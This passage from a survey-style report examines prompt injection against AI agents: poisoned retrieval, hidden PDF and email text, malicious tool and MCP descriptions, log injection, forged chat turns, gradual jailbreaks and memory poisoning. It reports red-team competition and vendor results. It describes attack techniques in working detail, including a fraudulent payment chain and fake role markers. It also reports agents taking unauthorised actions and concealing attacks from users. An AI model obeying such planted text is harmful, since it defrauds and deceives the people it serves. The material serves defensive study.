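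However, attackers can prepare for these conditions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to write passages that survive splitting and rewording. These passages succeeded 88% of the time, with a loss of only 7% after rewording. Newer and larger models did not resist them much better, and the success rate stayed between 86 and 92% across a range of models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main dataset consists of questions about the Harry Potter books, and at least some of them, such as which team has the ball at a given moment, make sense only with the passage. A model can't use its own knowledge to correct a false answer to such a question, so the attack might do worse on well-known facts.

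A larger collection offers some protection, but not much. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), planted texts reached the top ten 79.3% of the time in a collection of five million, which the paper describes as reduced effectiveness. Agents seem harder to attack. Zou and colleagues' attacks on an agent that searched in several steps succeeded only 52 to 72% of the time, perhaps because the attacker could not predict the search queries the agent wrote.

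### Falsehoods and instructions

The passages in *PoisonedRAG* contained falsehoods but no instructions, and the model did what the user asked using bad evidence. The instruction hierarchy doesn't help here, because it can stop the model from following orders in tool text, but the model still has to rely on that text for facts. If a product sheet falsely states that a rival has stopped making a part, the assistant can repeat this to the whole project list without disobeying anyone.

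Zou and colleagues compared the two approaches by planting direct instructions to give the wrong answer. The instructions worked 62% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 97% for falsehoods. Much of the gap came from retrieval, since the instructions filled only 73% of the places in the context. On HotpotQA, where the software retrieved nearly all the planted texts of both kinds, the rates were 93% for instructions and 99% for falsehoods. The models tested were from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist planted instructions. That training seems unlikely to help against a plausible false statement.

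Defences tend to cover either planted falsehoods or planted instructions. *RAGuard* (2026) protects against planted falsehoods but explicitly excludes planted instructions, attempts to slant opinions, and attempts to flood a collection with irrelevant passages. Slanting opinions is a separate problem because it doesn't require any false facts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues used planted text to raise the share of negatively worded answers to controversial questions from 6% to 60% on one model.

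In practice, an attacker can use both. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the open web. In each, the attackers pushed their pages up the search rankings and hid text in the pages for AI agents to read. One page was disguised as software documentation and contained instructions for agents to pay for a fake licence key. When Zscaler ran its own agent on the page with 26 models, four made the payment, which shows that a single retrieved page can lead an agent to take a harmful action.

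The other page impersonated a cryptocurrency service and claimed to be the authoritative site. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the page legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real service. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, none of the models did. The test was small, but the result fits how ranking works, since a planted passage does best when there are no good passages to compete with it.

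### Harmless documents and unsafe answers

Documents can make a model less safe even if nobody has tampered with them. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, they used a standard keyword search to choose the five best-matching paragraphs from about 20 million in the English Wikipedia, and instructed the model to answer only from those. They used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether the answers were safe. Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and they spread from 7 of 16 risk categories to all 16.

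To test whether Wikipedia had supplied the dangerous information, the researchers had two models judge the retrieved paragraphs. They counted a set of five as unsafe if both judges objected to at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the models. The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by how often each kind of set occurred.

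| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All retrieval (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |

For Llama-3-8B, the calculation is $0.947 \times 7.9 + 0.053 \times 31.5 \approx 9.2$. Unsafe documents are far more dangerous but rare, so they account for only 1.7 of the 9.2 points. The other 7.5 come from questions whose documents were labelled safe. Some of those documents may have been unsafe, because a paragraph counted as unsafe only if both judges agreed. However, the researchers checked a sample by hand and found the method effective.

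An and colleagues then read some of the unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with safe documents. In some, the model had turned harmless information to a harmful use. One model, for example, drew on an article about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. In others, the model added dangerous details from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse questions asked without documents, and that a request to summarise sources looks like a different task.

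Their comparison is also confounded, because the prompt with documents had different instructions from the prompt without them. The instruction to answer from sources might account for part of the change. It can't easily account for all of it, because when the researchers varied only the number of documents, more documents tended to produce more unsafe answers. Zou and colleagues found that retrieving extra passages weakens an attack once all the planted ones have been retrieved, since the rest are clean. But defenders who add clean passages this way may also make the model more willing to answer a harmful question.

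Gemma-7B seems to be an exception only because it was bad at using documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text, it refused 22% of the time and answered only 43% correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better exception. It had the highest accuracy on the harmless questions and still gave few unsafe answers, so retrieval does not have to make a capable model much less safe. All eleven models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

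Retrieval also disrupted some attacks. The researchers optimised strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions when no documents were in the context, but most of these strings failed once documents were added. A safety test without retrieval can therefore overestimate or underestimate how safe a model is with retrieval.

### Text that people cannot see

A person who checks a file before giving it to an assistant may not see everything the model will read. A PDF contains instructions for drawing each page as well as text that software can extract, and the extracted text may not match what the page shows. The author can place words off the page, make them white, or make them too small to read. Web pages and emails can also hide text, for example in code comments that a browser never displays.

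In June 2025, hidden instructions to AI reviewers were discovered in scientific papers on the preprint server arXiv. One paper ended with a line in white text that asked for a positive review. *Publish to Perish* (2025) ran a simple test of this and found no clear effect, because the model rated the paper highly even without the hidden line. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites a rise in review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but its own test showed no change when the prompt explicitly asked for a critical review. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It.* (2025) tested 26 rejected papers on four commercial models and found that carefully worded hidden text reliably changed the tone of the review. The effect evidently depends on the wording of the hidden text and on what the reviewer asks the model to do.

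The strongest evidence that hidden text works outside the laboratory comes from the machine-learning conference ICML. According to *IntraGuard* (2026), ICML used hidden text in 2026 to catch reviewers who broke its rules, and rejected the submissions of 398 of them. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) explains how such a trap can work. The organisers hide a request in the manuscript for the review to include a particular marker, which reveals when a reviewer has pasted in a chatbot's answer. If ICML's trap was of this kind, hundreds of reviewers' chatbots followed text that the reviewers had not noticed. Nobody knows how many other chatbots ignored it. *IntraGuard* also suggests that hidden text is less likely to work in long manuscripts than in short documents such as résumés, because it is more likely to get lost in parsing or receive low priority from the model.

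*PhantomLint* (2025) reports many job applicants' CVs with hidden prompts, almost all of which asked the model to recommend the candidate. It also reports hidden prompts in theses, a book chapter and personal web pages.

Criminals have also adopted this technique. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a phishing email that the security company Barracuda had analysed. The email had a password-protected attachment to trap the human recipient and hidden text that could lead the recipient's AI assistant to describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Someone who would have ignored the email might open it after reading that summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It also described an invoice email that contained hidden instructions for the assistant to include in its summary an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. The purchasing assistant would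 be an obvious target for this kind of email.

Filters that run after extraction are at a disadvantage because extraction discards what may be the best evidence of an attack, which is that the text was invisible. Thienpreecha and Subramanian built 29,322 PDFs, including 9,774 with hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a commonly used injection classifier, missed many of the attacks when it received only the extracted text. A detector that used both the text and the file's structure did much better. In all 973 pairs of files made from the same base document, it gave the file with the hidden instruction a higher suspicion score than the harmless one. Structure alone was a weak guide, and the researchers caution that their generated, one-page files do not establish how well the detector would work on real ones.

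A model that notices hidden text still has to decide what to do with it. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (November 2026), Howard described a small test with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. One version of the PDF also contained an invisible sixth problem and several other hidden additions, including a request for the AI to identify itself. Howard asked Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to prepare a complete answer sheet. Both solved the invisible problem when given the altered version, but did not act on the request to identify themselves or the other odd demands. Neither added a sixth problem when given the ordinary version.

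Both assistants noticed the discrepancy. Claude explained in its answer sheet that the problem did not appear on the printed page and that it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it was treating hidden notes to AI systems as content rather than instructions, and solved the problem anyway. Each assistant ran only once on each version, so the test cannot show how common this is. An extra answer with a clear note also does little harm. The hidden problem looked like part of the job, which is why the assistants answered it after rejecting the odder requests. The user had asked for answers to the quiz, which gave the file delegated authority to set the questions, and one more question did not conflict with anything she had said.

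## Instructions that arrive in tool outputs and tool descriptions

The hidden quiz problem changed only an answer. If an assistant can send emails or prepare payments, a planted sentence can also change its actions. Each action returns more text, which can change the next action.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the employee in the purchasing department asks her assistant to find a supplier's invoice in her inbox, check it against the company's records and prepare the payment. The assistant has three tools, which read email, search the company's files and fill in payment forms. An outsider who knows about the invoice has sent her an email in the supplier's name and uploaded a file to the folder that the company shares with its suppliers.

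| Step | Tool call | Who wrote the result | Effect on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the inbox | Anyone who has her address, including the outsider | His email cites the real invoice and says that a certain file contains the supplier's new bank details |
| 2 | Search the company's files for the invoice and the file | The company's accountants wrote the invoice record, and the outsider wrote the file | The context now has two texts that give the new account number |
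| 3 | Fill in the payment form | The payment software | The software confirms that the form is ready, and the assistant reports this to the employee |

Write $q_t$ for the request that the model sends to a tool at step $t$, and $o_t$ for the result. Since every result stays in the history, the outsider's influence can pass along a chain:

$$o_1 \rightarrow q_2 \rightarrow o_2 \rightarrow q_3$$

At step 2 the email has changed only a search term, which no filter for dangerous actions would stop. The same man wrote the email and the search result, but the result looks like independent confirmation because it comes from the company's own system and agrees with the email. The role tag on each text records only that a tool returned it. At step 3 the amount, invoice number and supplier's name are all genuine, and only the account number is wrong.

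A second lookup helps only when the attacker can't write to the second source. If outsiders could not write to that folder, the search would return only the account number the accountants had on record. The model would then have two conflicting numbers and a good reason to stop and ask.

### Why permissions determine the harm

The damage an email can do depends on what the assistant is able to do, even though the model is equally likely to follow the email's instructions in each case. If the assistant can only read, the worst result is a misleading summary. If it can fill in a payment form that a person must approve, the approver might notice that the account number is wrong. If it can send the payment itself, the money may be gone before anyone looks.

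Whether an attacker can steal information also depends on the agent's permissions. *SoK*, a survey of injection attacks (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), reports that practitioners work on the assumption that nothing in the model's behaviour can make an agent safe once it combines private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The purchasing assistant has all three, since it can read company files, receive email from strangers and write to anyone. If it could not send anything outside the company, it could still prepare a false payment, but leaking the price comparison would be much harder.

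TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by the company Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts. The article also describes a test of Manus, an agent that can read a user's Gmail. When researchers at Salt Labs hid instructions in an email, Manus recognised them as malicious and warned the user. The researchers then disguised harmless code in an unusual encoding. Manus ran the code while trying to decode it, and warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reports that the flaw can no longer be exploited. A warning that comes after code has run can't undo what the code did, so the delay would have mattered much less if Manus had been unable to run code.

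An agent can also misuse its permissions when nobody has planted malicious instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's newest main model, includes tests in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items. The older GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0%, and Astra at 6.8%. When the developers gave the models a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of sending out data it should have kept private, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests were deliberately difficult, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

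### Web pages, code and machine logs

Email is an obvious route for outsiders, but tools return many other kinds of text. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. An attacker can improve his odds by placing text where agents will look, since they don't visit pages at random. In a software project, he can put it in a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change. The survey also lists confirmed flaws in two Microsoft products. An attacker could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything, and could run code of his choice through GitHub Copilot.

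Logs are a less obvious case because software writes them. A web server, for example, records each visitor's request and browser name. But the visitor's software supplies both, and the visitor can make it send any text. The visitor needs no account with the company, and the text stays in the log, where a model may read it when someone later asks about the log.

Security teams now use language models to summarise logs and sort alerts. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those logs contain instructions. They built a set of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial, and gave it to three commercial models. The attacks tried to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without added defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% in the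 worst case. An intruder might therefore be able to keep an intrusion out of the model's summary even though the log still records it.

The researchers also split instructions across several log entries. Each fragment could pass a filter that inspected entries one at a time, but the model read them together and followed the combined instruction 76.4% of the time. A combination of input filtering, stronger prompts and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4%. However, 8.4% of attacks still worked, and an attacker can write to a public server's log as often as he likes. A fifth of the entries in the collection were adversarial, probably far more than in most real logs, so the study is better evidence of whether models obey log text than of how often such attacks happen.

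These rates are much higher than those Zhao and colleagues found for attacks through web pages and local content, though the comparison is loose because the models and attacks were different. One possible reason for the difference is that developers have trained models on planted instructions in web pages and emails but less often on those in logs.

Other agents can also write tool output. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task in which they could find a simulated message board filled with posts urging agents to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed none of them. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the gap between the models is more informative than the rates.

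### Tool descriptions and skill files

Before the employee types anything, the context already contains a description of what each tool does, when to use it and what information to supply. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The operator of an MCP server, which may be a company the user has never heard of, writes the descriptions of its tools, and the agent's software loads them when it connects to the server.

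A malicious tool description can influence an agent that never calls the tool. Suppose the purchasing assistant has a currency converter whose description contains an instruction about how to fill in payment forms. That instruction is in the model's context even when every invoice is in euros and the assistant never uses the converter. The description can affect every task for as long as the tool stays connected, whereas a planted email affects only the tasks in which the assistant reads it.

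Models are worse at resisting these attacks than attacks through web pages. Zhao and colleagues tested five undefended models on two sets of attacks through MCP, and the models withstood an average of 62% of the attacks in one set and 76% in the other. They withstood an even smaller share of attacks through skill files. A description has to direct the model to some extent, and a skill file consists largely of directions. The researchers argue that a harmful addition may therefore be worded just like legitimate guidance, and that recognising it requires knowing what the user wants to achieve.

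MCP treats tool descriptions as untrusted by default, according to Damianakis and Psounis. In their summary of several vendors' documents, the descriptions of a developer's own tools have high authority, but descriptions that arrive through MCP have none, and neither do web pages and emails. The two kinds of description can look identical in the context. A model also can't ignore an MCP description, because it needs the description to use the tool. It has to accept what the description says about the tool and reject anything it says about the rest of the task. A protocol rule can tell software developers to treat the text with suspicion, but it can't ensure that the model separates the two.

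Defenders can inspect tool descriptions and skill files before a task starts, whereas an email may arrive halfway through. If the provider changes a description or skill file, defenders have to inspect it again.

### The public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions to attack AI systems, held one on AI agents with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, across 44 harmful behaviours (Gray Swan, 2025). In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) then used the competition data to build a benchmark on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all tested agents. The competition rate is lower because it includes participants' failed drafts of attacks.

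*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes the design and results of a second Gray Swan competition, devoted to indirect prompt injection. The partners included the UK institute, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and several AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

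The organisers prepared 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or managing email, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each began with a conversation in which a user had asked for something harmless. The participant could fill one slot in an email, file or web page, and the agent then had one turn, which could include several tool calls. In one scenario, the user wanted to know about urgent emails, and the participant had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

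Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2%. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The success rate was 4.8% for agents with tools, 3.1% for graphical interfaces and 2.5% for coding. The researchers suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training.

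Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, but in about 12,000 attempts participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results by model, which excluded four from a pilot round. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace against every model, so there was little sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on what attackers could achieve in a single turn, because participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call to aim for. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their protective filters, and most models ran without their reasoning mode. But the results are an average over hundreds of people with different levels of skill, so "upper bound" is too strong. In a separate Gray Swan benchmark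 of very strong attacks, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attack on the same model worked 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

### What the user sees

Older benchmarks such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent count an attack as successful if the agent does what the attacker wants. The 2026 competition also required that the agent's final reply not reveal the attack. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the reply without access to the planted text or the agent's private reasoning. The attack succeeded only if the reply reached a set threshold on every criterion.

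Some scenarios required the assistant to give a false explanation as well as stay silent about the attack. In one, the user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker had to make it post a one-star review and tell her that the five-star review was online. In seven of the 41 scenarios, the organisers checked only the assistant's action and did not require concealment.

The user could have found the truth in the record of tool calls, but these records are often too long to inspect in practice. The payment example would be even harder to catch, because the assistant could truthfully report that it had prepared the payment for the correct invoice and amount. The employee would have to check the account number against a source that the outsider could not alter.

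A model can deceive the user without any aim of its own, because planted text can include instructions about what to leave out. Almost 120,000 attempts included an instruction to keep something from the user, but only 3.0% of these succeeded, slightly less than the average. Attempts that supplied the wording of the reply succeeded slightly more often, at 3.9%.

The condition also makes the headline rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's replies met them in only 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so its headline rate of 0.5% implies that it took that action in about 2% of attempts. The headline rate may be the relevant one for an agent that only drafts payments, because a user who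 sees something odd in the reply can still cancel, but the rate of harmful action matters more if the agent can send money.

### What transferred between models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5, although they worked 25 to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same asymmetry. An attack that works on the strongest model will probably work on many others, so developers of weaker models have reason to worry about attacks designed for other models.

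The rerun also showed that a single trial can be unreliable, since some attacks failed on the model they had originally broken. The organisers had run each attack only once per model during the competition, so a model that withstood an attack might still fail on another try.

Some attacks needed only small changes to work in new settings. The largest group, 63 nearly identical texts by one participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They presented the conversation as a simulation and the attacker's text as its control panel. Other common strategies also imitated sources with more authority. Fake reasoning had the highest success rate in the competition, 4.3%, and attacks that used fake message boundaries or invented user and assistant messages were among the three strategies that transferred best. These results fit the evidence that models infer a text's role partly from its style,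 but they support it only weakly, because most attempts combined several strategies and the leading ones had similar success rates.

General ability did not reliably protect a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on a difficult science test, but participants' attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on that test and vulnerability was weak and could easily have been due to chance. The researchers think a model's family and training matter more.

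The organisers said they would try to update the benchmark every quarter. At least one later round took place, because OpenAI mentions attacks from an April 2026 arena in its account of Astra.

### The developers' own results

Developers now use Gray Swan's attacks to test new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July. The table compares some of these with OpenAI's September results for Astra. "Within 15 attempts" means that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded.

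| Model | Who published the result | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | not given | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | not given | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | not given | 8.5% |

The two companies' tests differed, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other, so the table doesn't give a direct ranking of Opus 5 and Astra. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was a little under a third, which suggests Opus 5 resists these attacks better. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks from the 2026 arenas.

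These figures don't cover Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, both announced in September 2026. According to VentureBeat, Google published no absolute injection rates for the earlier Gemini 3. In the transfer tests by Dziemian and colleagues, 16% of the collected attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A model's failure rate can depend more on the setting and the attacker than on the model's version. Opus 4.8 failed in 0.5% of single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In a coding environment, against a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks to the model, its failure rate was 7.03%, according to Anthropic results reported by VentureBeat. Safeguards reduced that to 2.09%. For Opus 5 working in a browser, Anthropic reported no successful attacks across 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That headline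 is too optimistic, because text that imitates the user's role, as in the tests by Edelman and colleagues, can still succeed against Opus 5.

In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through chat but 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A test that covered only chat would have missed the higher rate. The rate for hidden instructions fell to 0.21% with Astra.

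But OpenAI also used GPT-Red to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with Astra, so the 0.21% partly measures resistance to an attacker used in training. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks is better evidence of progress, although that test isn't entirely independent of training either. OpenAI evaluated GPT-Red on a replica of the competition's arena, and after the competition Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models to help it improve those models.

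## Instructions that persist in chat history, memory and summaries

A planted email can influence an assistant only while its text is in the context. Chat history, memory and summaries keep text there longer and sometimes bring it back with a different label.

### Whether past turns are genuine

A language model keeps nothing between requests. When the employee in the purchasing department sends her tenth message, the software usually sends the model the first nine again, along with the model's nine replies. The model has no separate record to compare them with, so if somebody has edited one of the replies, the model treats the edited version as its own.

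Who can make such an edit depends on where the history is stored. In an ordinary chat app, the company keeps the conversation on its servers, and the user can change only her own messages. With many developer APIs, the developer's program stores the conversation and sends every message, labeled by role, with each request. The program can insert an assistant turn that the model never wrote, such as one where the model agrees to something it would normally refuse. Developers have good reasons to edit history, for example to shorten it or to show the model a sample answer. But if the program runs in the user's browser and the developer's server forwards whatever messages it receives, the user can rewrite the history too.

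The vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise give assistant turns little or no authority, though vendors rank them differently. A forged assistant turn can still influence the model's next reply, because models tend to continue what they appear to have begun.

A provider can prevent forgery by storing the conversation itself and accepting only the new message. It could also let the client hold the history but attach a code to each turn:

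$$s_i = \text{MAC}_k(s_{i-1}, r_i, c_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the role of turn $i$, $c_i$ is its content, and $k$ is a secret key. MAC stands for message authentication code, a short string that only someone with the key can compute. Each code depends on the previous one, so a client that changes, removes or reorders an earlier turn can't produce valid codes for the turns that follow.

A valid code shows that the provider handled this text in this order and with this role, but like a role tag, it doesn't identify who wrote the text. The codes also prevent clients from making legitimate edits, so a client that wants to shorten a long conversation would need the provider to shorten it or approve the shortened version.

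### Text that imitates a conversation

An attacker who can't alter the chat history can still write a document that looks like a chat history. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested this on agents in *ChatInject*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their attacker controlled only what a tool returned and could not see the user's request or the system prompt. Some attacks used a plain instruction, and others used an invented seven-turn dialogue in which a user and an assistant discussed the harmful action and agreed that it was necessary. The researchers tried both kinds with and without imitations of the markers that the target model's software places between messages.

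The table shows average success rates for six models with public message formats on two standard benchmarks. Three of the four dialogue averages are calculated from the results for each model.

| Planted text | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, imitated format | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, imitated format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single instruction | 15.1% | 45.9% | 5.2% | 32.1% |
| Invented dialogue | 7.7% | 52.3% | 20.0% | 39.0% |

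The dialogue was more effective than a bare instruction on AgentDojo even without the formatting, but on InjecAgent only with it. The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, the formatted dialogue raised the success rate against GLM-4.5 from 0.1% to 71.5%, but only from 0.1% to 16.9% against gpt-oss-120b. The success rate against Grok-2, whose own format has weak markers between roles, changed much less than it did for most models.

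Attackers don't need to know the exact format. Chang and colleagues also tested three commercial models whose formats are secret, using formats borrowed from open models. On AgentDojo, using the format of OpenAI's open model raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%.

Part of the effect might come from software that fails to neutralise special tokens in tool outputs. That can't explain all of it, because the attacks still worked better than the plain versions after the researchers randomly altered a tenth of the characters in the markers. Many of the altered markers could no longer match a reserved token, so the models were probably responding to the resemblance to one, as the work on role confusion would predict. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, but the newer models that Edelman and colleagues tested in 2026 were still vulnerable to text that imitated the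 user's role.

### Requests that escalate gradually

A user who wants to misuse an assistant can build up a history honestly, one acceptable message at a time. Suppose that three suppliers have submitted sealed bids and the purchasing assistant may discuss averages but must not reveal any single bid. A user asks for the average of all three, and the assistant answers €90,000. Later he asks for the average without the first supplier, and the answer is €85,000. He can now calculate the first supplier's bid:

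$$3 \times 90{,}000 - 2 \times 85{,}000 = 100{,}000$$

The rule allows each question, but the answers together break it. In a jailbreak, the requests usually also escalate. The user starts with general questions, asks for a little more detail each time, and refers back to what the model has already said. Each step is small, but the last request may be far from anything the model would have answered at the start. The earlier answers also remain in the context as examples of compliance, and many-shot jailbreaking uses far more of these examples.

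The detector by Hu and colleagues, which compares turns with one another, can pick up such patterns, including a return to a topic that the assistant had refused. It can also look back at individual words in any turn. In a test on 14,038 conversations, 95.9% of those it flagged were jailbreaks (precision), and it found 92.1% of all the jailbreaks (recall), for an F1 score of 0.94. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the alternatives, scored 0.07 lower and had twice the false alarm rate. When the researchers replaced the comparison between turns with a simple average, performance fell significantly, which suggests that the order of turns and the relations between them carry information.

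Precision would be much lower in a service where attacks are rare. If half of the test conversations were jailbreaks, the published figures would imply that the detector wrongly flags about 4% of harmless ones. With one jailbreak per thousand conversations, it would then raise about 43 false alarms for each jailbreak it caught. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer check, but not if it ends the conversation. The published figures also describe whole conversations, so they don't show how early the detector would have raised the alarm. Because the detector keeps only the latest 24 turns, a patient user could set up an attack in turns it no longer sees.

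### Memory that outlasts the session

Starting a new conversation clears the chat history but not the agent's saved memory, so an attacker's instruction stored there can take effect weeks later. If several users share a memory, the instruction can also take effect in another user's session.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, a study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, showed that an ordinary user could plant such text without direct access to the memory. Their agents stored each past question with the reasoning that answered it. When a new question $q$ arrived, the software retrieved the $k$ most similar records and showed them to the model as examples:

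$$(q_1, R_1), (q_2, R_2), \dots, (q_k, R_k), q$$

In one version, the attacker wanted a medical agent to answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. He asked normal questions about the first patient but added a false claim that her data was now filed under the second. The agent reasoned from that claim, and the software saved the question and the reasoning. The attacker repeated this with shorter and shorter versions of the claim, until the saved question looked ordinary and only the saved reasoning contained the error. When a clinician later asked about the first patient, the agent retrieved these records and copied their reasoning.

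The researchers tested three agents using GPT-4 or GPT-4o: a shopping agent, a question-answering agent, and a medical agent, which they ran on two databases. For each of six combinations of agent, model and data, they chose nine pairs of a victim and a substitute. They mixed 10 or 15 attack questions per pair with 30 or 50 harmless ones from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the intended false reasoning, as did 76.8% of later questions about the victim. The rate for later questions ranged from 57% for patient records in one medical database to 99% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. All but the question-answering agent handled unrelated questions about as well as before, so a general drop in quality would not have revealed the attack on them.

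Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) re-tested the attack in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* and found far lower rates. They tried 50 wordings of it on one pair of patients. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the victim, the rates fell to 6.7% and zero. Llama still accepted the false claim almost every time the attacker made it, but did not apply it to the later question.

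The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Sunil and colleagues gave the attacker only two questions per attempt in this comparison, and their software retrieved records by similarity of spelling. In the main tests by Dong and colleagues, the harmless questions had nothing to do with the victim, so correct records about her rarely competed with the planted ones. When they raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success fell from 69% to 31% in one medical database but hardly changed for the shopping agent. Correct records about the same person or product seem to protect best, so a newly admitted patient, who has few records, would be most exposed. The evidence, from one pair of patients and two small models, is too limited to treat a well-filled memory as a defence.

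Screening the attacker's questions is also difficult. A GPT-4o judge with instructions written for this attack flagged 131 of 135 malicious questions in one medical setting but none of the 135 in the shopping setting. With general instructions to flag anything risky, it flagged 123 of the malicious medical questions but also 34 of 50 harmless questions.

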